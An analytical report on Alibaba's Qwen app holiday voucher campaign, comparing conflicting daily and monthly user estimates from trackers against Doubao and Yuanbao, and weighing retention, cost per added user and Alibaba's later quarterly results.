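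Users learn nothing about an AI assistant from a draw. Tencent and Baidu attached tasks to theirs, but this helped only partly, because a user who just wanted another draw could get it with any picture. Alibaba avoided this problem because users had to use the assistant for a real errand to get the tea.

After receiving cash, users also have no reason to open the app again until the next draw. Users with a voucher return at least once more to spend it, and someone with ten vouchers may return ten times. This makes an app look popular for as long as the vouchers last. AICPB.com credited the Qwen app's smaller decline to its "practical, everyday use cases", but it published that judgement on 25 February, when Yuanbao's main draws had been over for more than a week and Alibaba's vouchers were still valid.

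The typical reward was smaller at Tencent, too. If all 114 million of Yuanbao's monthly users took part, they received an average of just under 9 yuan each over the whole campaign, while a single Qwen voucher was worth up to 25. Diandian thought that a real cup of tea appealed to people more than passing codes around on social media. Tencent's pool was also fixed, so each additional participant reduced the average share. Alibaba gave each customer the same 25 yuan however many took part, which kept the offer attractive but meant the company could not know the total cost in advance.

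## How many people used each app

Doubao had the most daily users of any assistant at the holiday's peak by every available count, but the trackers disagree about which app came second. QuestMobile counted 73.5 million people using the Qwen app on its busiest day. AICPB.com counted 30 million, fewer than it counted for Tencent's Yuanbao. QuestMobile's figure is more believable because it fits the number of orders Alibaba reported, though neither tracker seems to have published how it made its holiday counts.

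### Daily users by tracker

Most of the QuestMobile figures in the table come from the Morgan Stanley analysis that Wallstreetcn summarised, and the AICPB.com figures come from Pan and Goh. All are in millions of daily users.

| App | Date | QuestMobile | AICPB.com | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen app | 5 February | 7.07 | under 10 (early February) | – |
| Qwen app | 6 February | 58.5 | – | – |
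| Qwen app | 7 February | 73.5 (peak) | – | Alibaba: "slightly higher", no figure |
| Qwen app | 16 February | – | 30 (peak) | – |
| Doubao | 7 February | 78.7 | about 25 (early February) | – |
| Doubao | 10 February | 84 | – | – |
| Doubao | 16 February | 144.5 (peak) | over 100 | Diandian: 100 |
| Yuanbao | Before the peak | 7 (January) | 20 (early February) | – |
| Yuanbao | 16 February | 40.5 (peak) | 50 (peak) | Tencent: over 50, day not given |

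MoonFox also put Doubao first, with Yuanbao second and the Qwen app behind them. Nikkei Asia reported this ranking but gave no daily figures and didn't explain what MoonFox had measured. It described Yuanbao as following "closely behind" Doubao, but Yuanbao's peak daily count was 28 percent of Doubao's according to QuestMobile and at most half according to AICPB.com. MoonFox may therefore have ranked the apps by another measure, such as new users or downloads.

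### Seven million users before the campaign, or 17 million

Morgan Stanley put the Qwen app's daily users at about 17 million before the campaign, more than twice QuestMobile's count of 7.07 million for 5 February. The bank's figure is probably an average of weekly users, because Wallstreetcn's summary gives 17 million as both the daily level before the campaign and the average number of weekly users since the start of the year.

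The Qwen app can't in practice have had 17 million users both daily and weekly, because every user would have had to open it every day. Doubao had an average of 179 million weekly users and 84 million daily ones on 10 February, or about two to one. With 17 million weekly and 7.07 million daily users, the Qwen app's ratio would be 2.4 to one, which is quite ordinary. AICPB.com's count of under 10 million in early February also supports the lower daily figure.

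The weekly average of 17 million must also have excluded the campaign weeks. QuestMobile counted 134 million weekly users for the Qwen app from 2 to 8 February and 165 million the following week, and including either week would have raised the average far above 17 million.

Starting from 7.07 million daily users, the Qwen app had gained about 66.4 million at its peak, rather than the 56.5 million that Morgan Stanley calculated. With the larger gain, Alibaba's announced 3 billion yuan comes to about 45 yuan per added user instead of 53, and the estimated 4 to 5 billion yuan it spent on vouchers comes to roughly 60 to 75 yuan per added user.

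The correction also changes which app gained the most. By QuestMobile's figures, the Qwen app's giveaway, the largest announced, brought the largest increase in daily users, though by a narrow margin and for a very short time. Doubao added 60.5 million daily users between 10 and 16 February, or 65.8 million counting from the 7th, and still had far more users because it started with so many. By AICPB.com's figures, Doubao gained the most, with at least 75 million, followed by Yuanbao with 30 million and the Qwen app with a little over 20 million.

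### How the two trackers disagree

AICPB.com's peak user count for the Qwen app is about 40 percent of QuestMobile's, but its peak for Yuanbao is 23 percent higher, so stricter counting by AICPB.com can't alone explain the differences. The two firms roughly agree on how many people used the Qwen app before the campaign, but their peaks for it differ by more than 40 million users and fall nine days apart.

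The Doubao figures for the night of the gala may be consistent. AICPB.com reported only that the app had passed 100 million users, which would also be true if it had 144.5 million. Diandian, which runs its own tracker, likewise reported only that Doubao had reached 100 million that day.

The figures for Doubao clearly conflict only for the days before the holiday. QuestMobile counted 78.7 million users on 7 February, while AICPB.com's figures imply only about 25 million daily users in that period, or about 36 million if its unpublished peak was as high as QuestMobile's.

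Twenty-five million daily users would be hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's average of 179 million weekly users for Doubao. Even if a different 25 million people opened the app each day, it would have only 175 million users in a week. Many people use an assistant several times a week, so the two firms must have been measuring different things, or one of them was badly wrong.

### How a tracker estimates use

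Only the company that runs an app can count all its users directly. An outside firm usually watches a sample of phones, called a panel, and scales up the results. If a country has a billion smartphones and the firm follows 10,000 of them, each phone in the panel represents 100,000 phones. If people open the Qwen app on 735 of the panel's phones on a Saturday, the firm reports 73.5 million users.

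A random panel of that size would usually give an estimate within about 5 million of the true number, and a panel of a million phones would usually come within about half a million. Random sampling error therefore can't explain the gap between 30 million and 73.5 million, even if both firms had quite small panels.

A panel that doesn't resemble the population is a more serious problem. If it includes too many young people in cities, it will exaggerate the use of apps they like. Firms correct for this by giving some phones more weight than others, but a correction that works in an ordinary month may fail when a giveaway suddenly brings in grandparents from small towns. This could help explain why two trackers' figures for the Qwen app agree for 5 February but not for its peak.

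QuestMobile publishes little about how it makes its estimates. Its product page lists more than 160 measures, a database of daily figures and "upgraded algorithms with AI features", but no panel size or sampling method. In the research notes to a smartphone report, QuestMobile explained which phone brands it had grouped together, but named only its own databases as sources. Its *Company Profile* names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the companies that use its data, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them, although this doesn't make its estimates accurate.

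AICPB.com's method is also unclear. Reuters called its data a "private survey" without further explanation. Some of the data can't have come from monitoring phones, since its figure of nearly 200 million Qwen orders matches the total Alibaba had released two days earlier. Its figure of 50 million for Yuanbao also matches Tencent's announcement of 18 February. AICPB.com may have measured Yuanbao independently, but it may also have used Tencent's figure, in which case the match isn't evidence that its other estimates are accurate.

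### Devices, people and versions

Some trackers count devices rather than people. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025) used data from the Chinese research firm iResearch, which counted Doubao on 48.2 million devices in January 2025 and 74.1 million in March. Such counts can include a person twice if they use the app on a phone and a laptop, and they include a couple who share a tablet only once.

The milk tea campaign gave people a reason to install the Qwen app on a second phone, because a new user earned vouchers for two accounts. A count of devices may therefore overstate how many people used the app at its peak. But extra phones would explain the whole gap between the QuestMobile and AICPB.com figures only if the average user had the app on about two and a half phones.

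Trackers also differ in which versions of an assistant they include. TechNode (2026) reported that QuestMobile's half-year study counted stand-alone AI apps separately from plug-ins and from the AI built into phones. By that count, Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May. *AI App半年考*, a Beijing News article by 杜 and 罗 (2026), cited Xsignal's estimate of about 500 million from March onwards, which included the website.

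This difference could explain why QuestMobile counted 40.5 million daily Yuanbao users while Tencent reported more than 50 million. Tencent may have included people who talked to the assistant inside WeChat, and QuestMobile would probably have left them out.

Counting website and PC users can't easily explain the gap between the Qwen app's figures. For AICPB.com's lower count to be correct for the app alone, more than 40 million people would have had to use Qwen only on a website or a PC on 7 February. That is unlikely, because the vouchers that had attracted so many users were in the phone app.

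### Checking the counts against orders

Alibaba's own order figures provide a check on the two peaks. The company reported 120 million orders in the six days from 6 to 11 February. If the Qwen app never had more than 30 million daily users, it had at most 180 million visits over those six days, counting each person once a day. Customers would then have placed at least two orders for every three visits, even though the app was overloaded and Alibaba stopped issuing vouchers for part of the period.

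That is possible, because a person with several vouchers could order more than once a day. But people also made 4.1 billion requests beginning "Qwen, help me" in the same six days, which is at least 23 per user per day if AICPB.com's figure is right. With QuestMobile's peak of 73.5 million users, the minimum is nine, which is much more plausible for people who spent only a few minutes a day in the app.

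QuestMobile found that only about a quarter of the app's users took part in the giveaway on the first two days, which fits the order figures even better. It put the number of participants at 14.8 million on 6 February, close to that day's 15 million orders, and at 19.7 million on 7 February, close to the average of 21 million orders a day from 7 to 11 February.

Wallstreetcn doesn't explain what QuestMobile meant by a participant, but the close match suggests someone who placed an order, or did something that nearly always led to one. If so, some of the three-quarters of Qwen app users who weren't counted as participants may still have wanted free tea. They could include people who saved their voucher for the following week and people who spent Friday afternoon trying to order and failed.

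Subtracting the participants and the roughly 7 million people who used the app on an ordinary day leaves about 37 million of Friday's users. Many of them must have wanted a voucher, since everyone who updated the app received one. The giveaway therefore probably drew well over a quarter of Friday's users, even if no more than about a quarter got a drink that day.

The match could be a coincidence if QuestMobile's participants were people who only opened the event page. Alibaba also had a strong incentive to publish large order numbers, and QuestMobile may have adjusted its estimates after seeing them. Still, a daily peak of 30 million users is hard to reconcile with the number of orders.

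### Second or third place

QuestMobile ranked the Qwen app second, with its peak daily users 33 million higher than those of Tencent's Yuanbao. AICPB.com ranked it third, 20 million behind Yuanbao. If AICPB.com is right, Tencent attracted more daily users than Alibaba after announcing a third as much spending.

The Qwen app probably came second. Even if QuestMobile missed some of Yuanbao's users and Tencent's figure of just over 50 million is right, the Qwen app's 73.5 million is clearly higher. Yuanbao would be ahead only if QuestMobile had overcounted the Qwen app's users by almost half, which the order figures make unlikely. The main reason for doubt is that MoonFox also ranked Yuanbao higher, but it is unclear what that ranking measured.

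These comparisons use each app's peak day, which was 7 February for the Qwen app and 16 February for Yuanbao. The gap may have been much smaller on the night of the gala, but the published figures do not include QuestMobile's count for the Qwen app that day.

QuestMobile's figures put the Qwen app 5.2 million users behind Doubao on 7 February, a gap of 7 percent. A 10,000-phone panel has a sampling error of about that size, so QuestMobile would need a considerably larger panel to be confident about which app was ahead.

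The Qwen app may have overtaken Doubao for a few days if AICPB.com's lower figures are right. They put Doubao at about 25 million daily users in early February, while the Qwen app was climbing from under 10 million to 30 million. Pan and Goh report no figure for February 7, so it is impossible to tell whether the Qwen app passed Doubao before Doubao's holiday surge. QuestMobile's much higher count for Doubao makes this unlikely, but a near tie that day is plausible.

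The Qwen app came almost as close to Doubao in weekly users. It had 165 million in the week of 9 to 15 February, 14 million fewer than Doubao's weekly average for the year so far. Doubao then reached 253 million in the week that began with the gala.

The Qwen app's weekly figures were high partly because different people used it on different days. In the week of 2 to 8 February, when the campaign ran only from Friday to Sunday, the app had 134 million weekly users but no more than 73.5 million on any one day. Many people probably opened it once or twice that weekend, got a voucher or gave up, and then stopped using it. This is more likely than Friday's users returning on Saturday, which would have required around 60 million other people to open the app on the remaining days.

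### Wu Jia's answer

On 15 February, Wu Jia responded to reports that the Qwen app had nearly matched Doubao on 7 February. According to Deep News, he said Alibaba's internal count was "slightly higher", but that daily users were not the company's main measure. He presumably meant higher than the published figure for the Qwen app, not Doubao's. Michigan Public noted that Alibaba had not released official numbers.

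Although Wu gave no number, the remark is evidence against AICPB.com's count. Wu had an interest in making the campaign look successful, but if the true figure was below 30 million, saying it was slightly higher than 73.5 million would have been a very large falsehood. The remark is much weaker evidence that the Qwen app passed Doubao. Alibaba's count would have needed to be 7 percent above QuestMobile's to reach Doubao's 78.7 million, and ByteDance's own count for Doubao may also have been higher than QuestMobile's.

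Wu said the company cared more about users' feedback and how often they asked "Qwen, help me", which he took as a sign that they were forming a habit. This is a reasonable aim for a shopping assistant, because a person who books one train ticket a month is worth more to Alibaba than someone who opens the app every day to look for a prize.

Alibaba reported 4.1 billion requests in the first six days of the campaign, but this total is a poor measure of habitual use because people had to talk to the assistant to spend a voucher. The number of requests the same people made a month later, with no vouchers to claim, would be a better measure. Alibaba published no figures with the total that would allow this comparison.

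### Three hundred million monthly users

Alibaba told investors in March that "consumer-facing Qwen" had passed 300 million monthly active users "across all platforms" in February (*Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results*, 2026). This is a monthly count, so it doesn't conflict with QuestMobile's daily peak of 73.5 million. But Alibaba didn't define "all platforms", and Alibaba Cloud (2026) repeated the figure in a paragraph about the Qwen app, where a reader could easily take it as a count of the app alone.

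The count most likely covers the phone app, website and PC version together, the definition Alibaba used in December when it announced 30 million monthly users. It could also be broader, because the business group that runs the Qwen app also included Quark and UC, two older Alibaba products, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 (2025).

Outside estimates for February vary by more than 100 million. The table gives monthly users in millions.

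| Source | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 100 (announced on 15 January) | over 300 |
| Xsignal | 72 | 322 |
| AICPB.com | about 31 | 203 |

AICPB.com's February figure of 203 million comes from GMT8 Press (2026), whose English text mistakenly gives it as 2.03 billion, more than the population of China. The January figure follows from the 552 percent growth in the same report, assuming AICPB.com was comparing the two months.

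Xsignal's estimate suggests that Alibaba could have reached 300 million users without counting Quark, whose users 杜 and 罗 list separately. If AICPB.com's estimate is right, about 100 million of the 300 million would have come from elsewhere, such as the website or other Alibaba products.

QuestMobile's weekly counts fit either estimate. The Qwen app must have had at least 165 million monthly users, because that many used it in a single week. To reach 300 million, another 135 million people would have had to use it in February but not that week. That is a lot, but it could have happened because many people opened the app only briefly during the campaign.

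Alibaba also reported that about 140 million people had made their first purchase through the Qwen app's AI by the end of February. Even if all of them were among that month's 300 million users, they made up less than half.

Doubao probably still had more monthly users than Qwen in February, when Alibaba was giving away free tea. Xsignal counted 528 million monthly users for Doubao in June, nearly 60 percent more than in January, so Doubao had at least 330 million before the holiday. That is slightly more than Xsignal's February figure for Qwen.

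## Use of the Qwen app after the vouchers ended

The Qwen app lost well over 100 million monthly users after February but still had far more than in January. In June, after all the holiday vouchers had expired, QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users for Qwen and 382 million for Doubao. Qwen's number of daily users is much less certain. In September, its users opened the app far less often than Doubao's users opened theirs.

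### The last days of February

The Qwen app's daily users fell 27 percent, from a peak of 30 million on 16 February to 22 million on 21 February, according to AICPB.com. Pan and Goh report that this was the smallest drop among the three apps in the survey, but they give no figures for Doubao or Yuanbao on 21 February.

The remaining 73 percent does not measure retention, which follows the same people over time. The 22 million includes people who already used the app before the campaign and may include others who first opened it that week. AICPB.com reported fewer than 10 million daily users in early February, so by its figures the app had kept at least 60 percent of the increase.

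*2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), a report by the Japanese investment bank Nomura, cites QuestMobile figures of 5.7 million daily users in January and 38 million in February, which are presumably monthly averages. The February average includes five quiet days before the campaign and the two days of very high use that opened it. Without those seven days, the average for 8 to 28 February is about 43 million.

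Use fell over those three weeks, with weekly users dropping from 165 million in the campaign's second week to 127 million in its third, so about 40 million daily users is a slightly high estimate for the end of the month. That is a little over half of QuestMobile's peak of 73.5 million and five to six times the level on 5 February.

### Did unspent vouchers keep people coming back?

Morgan Stanley also ranked the Qwen app first for user retention, ahead of Doubao and Yuanbao, but doubted the result would last. Alibaba had extended the first vouchers until 3 March, and the bank thought this explained part of the app's strength after the holiday, according to Wallstreetcn.

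The objection is sound, but the order figures suggest it has limits. From 12 to 23 February, people placed under 7 million orders a day through the app. If it had around 40 million daily users, at most about one in six ordered anything on a typical day. By AICPB.com's lower user counts, the share was at most about a third. Most visits therefore did not end with someone spending a voucher, although some people must have come to collect vouchers, or looked for something to buy and left.

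Figures from after 3 March are a better test, but they still need some care because the second set of vouchers, the "super" vouchers, was valid until 30 April. The monthly user count for March also includes anyone who opened the app on 2 March to use up a voucher from the first set. May and June are the first months in which neither set was valid.

The table gives monthly users in millions. The QuestMobile figures for March come from 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), and those for June from 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). The Xsignal figures come from 杜 and 罗.

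| Month | Qwen, QuestMobile | Doubao, QuestMobile | Qwen, Xsignal | Doubao, Xsignal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | 72 | about 330 |
| February | – | – | 322 | – |
| March | 166 | 345 | 170 to 190 | about 500 |
| June | 167 | 382 | over 200 | 528 |

(TechNode dated the figure of 382 million to May. It must be for June, because QuestMobile put Doubao at 368 million in May.)

According to Xsignal's figures, at least 130 million of the people who used Qwen in February, or about 40 percent, did not use it in March. By that measure, Morgan Stanley was right to distrust the February numbers.

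But the loss then stopped. QuestMobile's count for the Qwen app was almost the same in June as in March, although the last vouchers had expired in between, and Xsignal's count rose. In June, Xsignal's count was still above its January level by at least half of the increase between January and February. If vouchers had been the only reason people kept using the app, the number should have dropped again in May, but it didn't.

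Xsignal put Yuanbao at 79 million monthly users in June, nearly 40 percent below February. The Qwen app's user count fell about as steeply over the same months, by up to 38 percent, so the two apps look more alike by this measure than they did in late February. However, Yuanbao had lost users for two months in a row, while the Qwen app was growing again.

The later figures only partly address Morgan Stanley's objection, because they count monthly users and the bank was writing about daily users. A person who opened the app once in June counts as much in a monthly figure as someone who used it every morning. The app could have kept all 167 million monthly users while losing most of its daily ones.

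A steady total also doesn't mean that the same people stayed. Some of June's users may have joined in May for reasons unrelated to the vouchers, since Alibaba connected the full Taobao catalogue to the app that month. 杜 and 罗 also report that Qwen drew more media attention than any other Chinese AI app from April to June, ending Doubao's nine-month lead. They conclude that some of the holiday's new users kept using the app, which is probably true, but the monthly totals can't show how many.

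### Three minutes a day

Users spent an average of 6.3 minutes a day in the Qwen app before the campaign, 7 minutes in the week the milk tea giveaway began and 5 minutes the week after. The average was 3 minutes in the week of the gala, the lowest on record, according to Wallstreetcn. Doubao's average fell by only 15 percent.

One reading is that people had little attachment to the app and opened it only to place an order with the voucher. Li Hao, the loyal Doubao user, tried the Qwen app for the free tea. "After that, I didn't use it again," the 19-year-old delivery driver told NPR, whose report Michigan Public republished. He went back to Doubao, but he would still appear in Alibaba's count of first-time AI shoppers and in every tracker's monthly total for February.

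Alternatively, the app may have finished people's errands quickly. Someone who buys a train ticket in two minutes and leaves satisfied brings down the average, unlike someone who chats with Doubao for half an hour. Longer visits aren't necessarily better, either. The Qwen app's highest weekly average came in the week of the breakdown, when many people presumably spent their time trying to place orders that failed.

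Average time per user also falls when an app gains many light users, even if nobody uses it less than before. If the roughly 7 million people who used the Qwen app daily before the campaign still spent 6.3 minutes a day in it, the other 33 million must have averaged about 2.3 minutes for all 40 million to average 3. Total time spent in the app each day nearly tripled, from about 45 million minutes before the campaign to about 120 million.

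The comparison with Doubao is a little unfair, because newcomers and returning users made up about four-fifths of the Qwen app's daily users in late February, but only about two-fifths of Doubao's even on the night of the gala. The Qwen app's average would have fallen further than Doubao's even if newcomers to both apps had behaved the same way.

How often people return should help to distinguish between the two readings, since someone who finds an errand app useful will use it for the next errand. According to QuestMobile, users opened Doubao an average of 72.0 times each in September, DeepSeek 65.9 times, Yuanbao 38.7 times, and Kimi, the assistant from the start-up Moonshot, 26.2 times. The Qwen app's average was below 20.

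That is a poor result for an app that Alibaba wants people to open first for everyday needs. Yuanbao had lost most of its holiday users, but those who remained opened it about twice as often as the Qwen app's users opened theirs. The Qwen app's average may be low partly because the app kept occasional users, who still count in the monthly total.

Twenty visits a month would be plenty if most of them ended in a purchase. The number of people who ordered again at full price would measure attachment better than minutes or visits do, but Alibaba doesn't seem to have published it. Alibaba executives said in August that 250 million people had tried shopping through the app's AI since its launch, up from about 140 million by the end of February. It is a good sign for the feature that another 110 million people tried it in roughly six months without a comparable giveaway, although the holiday campaign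 had reached more people than that in 12 days. The total counts each person once and can never fall, so it still includes people who have stopped using the feature.

### The price of a user

Dividing the campaign's cost by the number of daily users it added gives a rough cost per user. The result depends on the spending figure, the source of the user count, and whether users are counted at the peak or later. The table uses both the announced 3 billion yuan and Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion. It counts only daily users above the pre-campaign level, which was about 7 million according to QuestMobile and 10 million according to AICPB.com.

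| Tracker and date | Added daily users | Cost per user at 3 billion yuan | Cost per user at 5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile, peak on 7 February | 66 million | 45 yuan | 75 yuan |
| QuestMobile, late February | 33 million | 91 yuan | 152 yuan |
| AICPB.com, peak on 16 February | 20 million | 150 yuan | 250 yuan |
| AICPB.com, 21 February | 12 million | 250 yuan | 417 yuan |

The highest estimate is about nine times the lowest, and the choice of tracker makes the largest difference, roughly a factor of three. AICPB.com's rows are slightly too high because it put the starting level at "less than" 10 million. If that level was 7 million, each user still using the app on 21 February would have cost 200 to 333 yuan.

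Based on QuestMobile's more believable counts and a voucher cost of 4 to 5 billion yuan, Alibaba paid about 120 to 150 yuan for each added daily user who remained at the end of February, twice the cost per added user at the peak. This range is more useful for judging the campaign than the peak figure, but it will still be too low if daily use kept falling in March.

These divisions don't prove that the vouchers brought the users, but the timing is strong evidence that they caused the peak. According to QuestMobile, the app gained more than 50 million daily users on the day the giveaway opened, and nothing else that happened that Friday could plausibly have brought in so many. But Alibaba was also advertising heavily, and news coverage of the queues and crashed pages must have attracted people who never got a voucher.

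It is much less clear why people were still using the app in late February. The app had been growing before the campaign, from an average of 5.7 million daily users in January to 7 million on 5 February, and would no doubt have gained a few million more by the end of the month. Alibaba also released a new model around New Year's Eve and sponsored four regional galas. To test the vouchers' effect properly, Alibaba could have withheld them from a random group of people and compared their later use of the app with everyone else's, but there is no sign that it did.

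A cost per user also treats all daily users as equally valuable. An app with 40 million daily users may have the same 40 million people every day, or a larger group who each use it about two days a week. The Qwen app seems to have been closer to the second case in the week of the gala, when it had 127 million weekly users and about 40 million daily users. The average weekly user opened it on 2.2 days out of seven, compared with 2.9 before the campaign.

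### Daily use by the end of the year

QuestMobile's February average of 38 million seems to be the latest published daily user count for the Qwen app. The Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that Doubao had more than 200 million daily users by the middle of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is well above Doubao's gala-night peak of about 144 million. TechNode's figure for September was also above 200 million.

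As a rough estimate from QuestMobile's visit counts, the Qwen app had fewer than 111 million visits a day in September, if it still had about 167 million monthly users and they each opened it fewer than 20 times that month. If Doubao had 200 million daily users, they each opened it about five times a day, based on the September total of 419 million monthly users reported in 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

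If the Qwen app's users also opened it five times on the days they used it, it had at most 22 million daily users, or 56 million if they opened it twice. Daily use in September could therefore have been half the late-February level or somewhat above it, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. In either case, Doubao was several times larger. Doubao's total of 419 million may also include people who used it outside the phone app, which would make its visits per day a little lower than estimated here.

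Between June and September, however, Doubao's visits per user fell by 6.1 percent and time per user by 7.8 percent, while both rose for DeepSeek. Doubao may just have been adding lighter users as it grew, as happened with the Qwen app in February on a much larger scale.

### Office work and paid plans

The Qwen brand has done better in office work. QuestMobile counted 46.7 million monthly users for Qwen's office product in October, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Tencent's WorkBuddy had 36.7 million, and Doubao's office product had 19.3 million. These counts combine phones, computers and the web, so they can't be added to the figures for the Qwen app, and many people presumably use both the app and the office product.

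In August Alibaba began charging for extra use of the app's office assistant. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans* (2026) lists three plans at 19, 49 and 128 yuan a month, or 200, 568 and 1,499 yuan a year. The plans give subscribers larger allowances for office tasks, and Alibaba separately sells credits for making videos. Basic use of the app is still free.

The paid plans suit people who use the app for reports and slides, so someone who came for milk tea in February has no obvious reason to buy one. The holiday campaign may therefore have done little to find paying customers, though it might have helped indirectly by getting the app onto the phones of people who later needed it for work. Alibaba can also earn commission when people shop through the assistant, at no extra cost to the user.

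Even a respectable number of subscribers would bring in little compared with what Alibaba spends. If 1 percent of the app's 167 million monthly users bought the cheapest plan, they would pay about 95 million yuan a quarter. The division that includes the app lost 10.5 billion yuan from July to September.

### The November results

Alibaba published those results on 19 November. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that the division's revenue rose 51 percent from a year earlier to 4.4 billion yuan. Its adjusted EBITA loss tripled from 3.4 billion yuan over the same period but was smaller than the previous quarter's 13.9 billion. Alibaba attributed the year-on-year increase in the loss to more spending on AI capabilities and the rising cost of running the models behind the Qwen app.

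The app did not lose all of this money. Alibaba created the division, AI Labs and Applications, in the April–June quarter by combining its AI model laboratories, the business group that runs the app, and its office product, QwenWork, according to a filing. The laboratories develop models that Alibaba also uses elsewhere and offers to its cloud customers. The results don't separate the laboratories' costs from the app's.

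The app cost Alibaba at most about 63 yuan per monthly user over the quarter, or 21 yuan a month, slightly more than the price of the cheapest plan. This limit assumes the app caused the whole loss, so the true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower.

Alibaba paid for the vouchers once, but it keeps paying to serve each user who stayed, and that cost rises as people give the assistant longer and more complicated tasks. In October Alibaba introduced Qwen Go!, an agent that runs on Alibaba's servers and carries out multi-step tasks across different platforms. If it becomes popular, the cost per user will probably rise again.

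Doubao has a similar problem on a larger scale. LatePost reported that the app was earning less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of the year, mostly from shopping commissions. That is less than 0.005 yuan for each of its 200 million daily users.

Alibaba can absorb the losses for now. Its e-commerce division earned 38.9 billion yuan by the same measure in the July-to-September quarter, more than three times what AI Labs and Applications lost. But the company also spent 50.5 billion yuan on data centres and other investments, and had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion. Eddie Wu told investors that Alibaba might reduce its long-term plans for building computing capacity, citing changes in government policy on computing around the world. He said he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.
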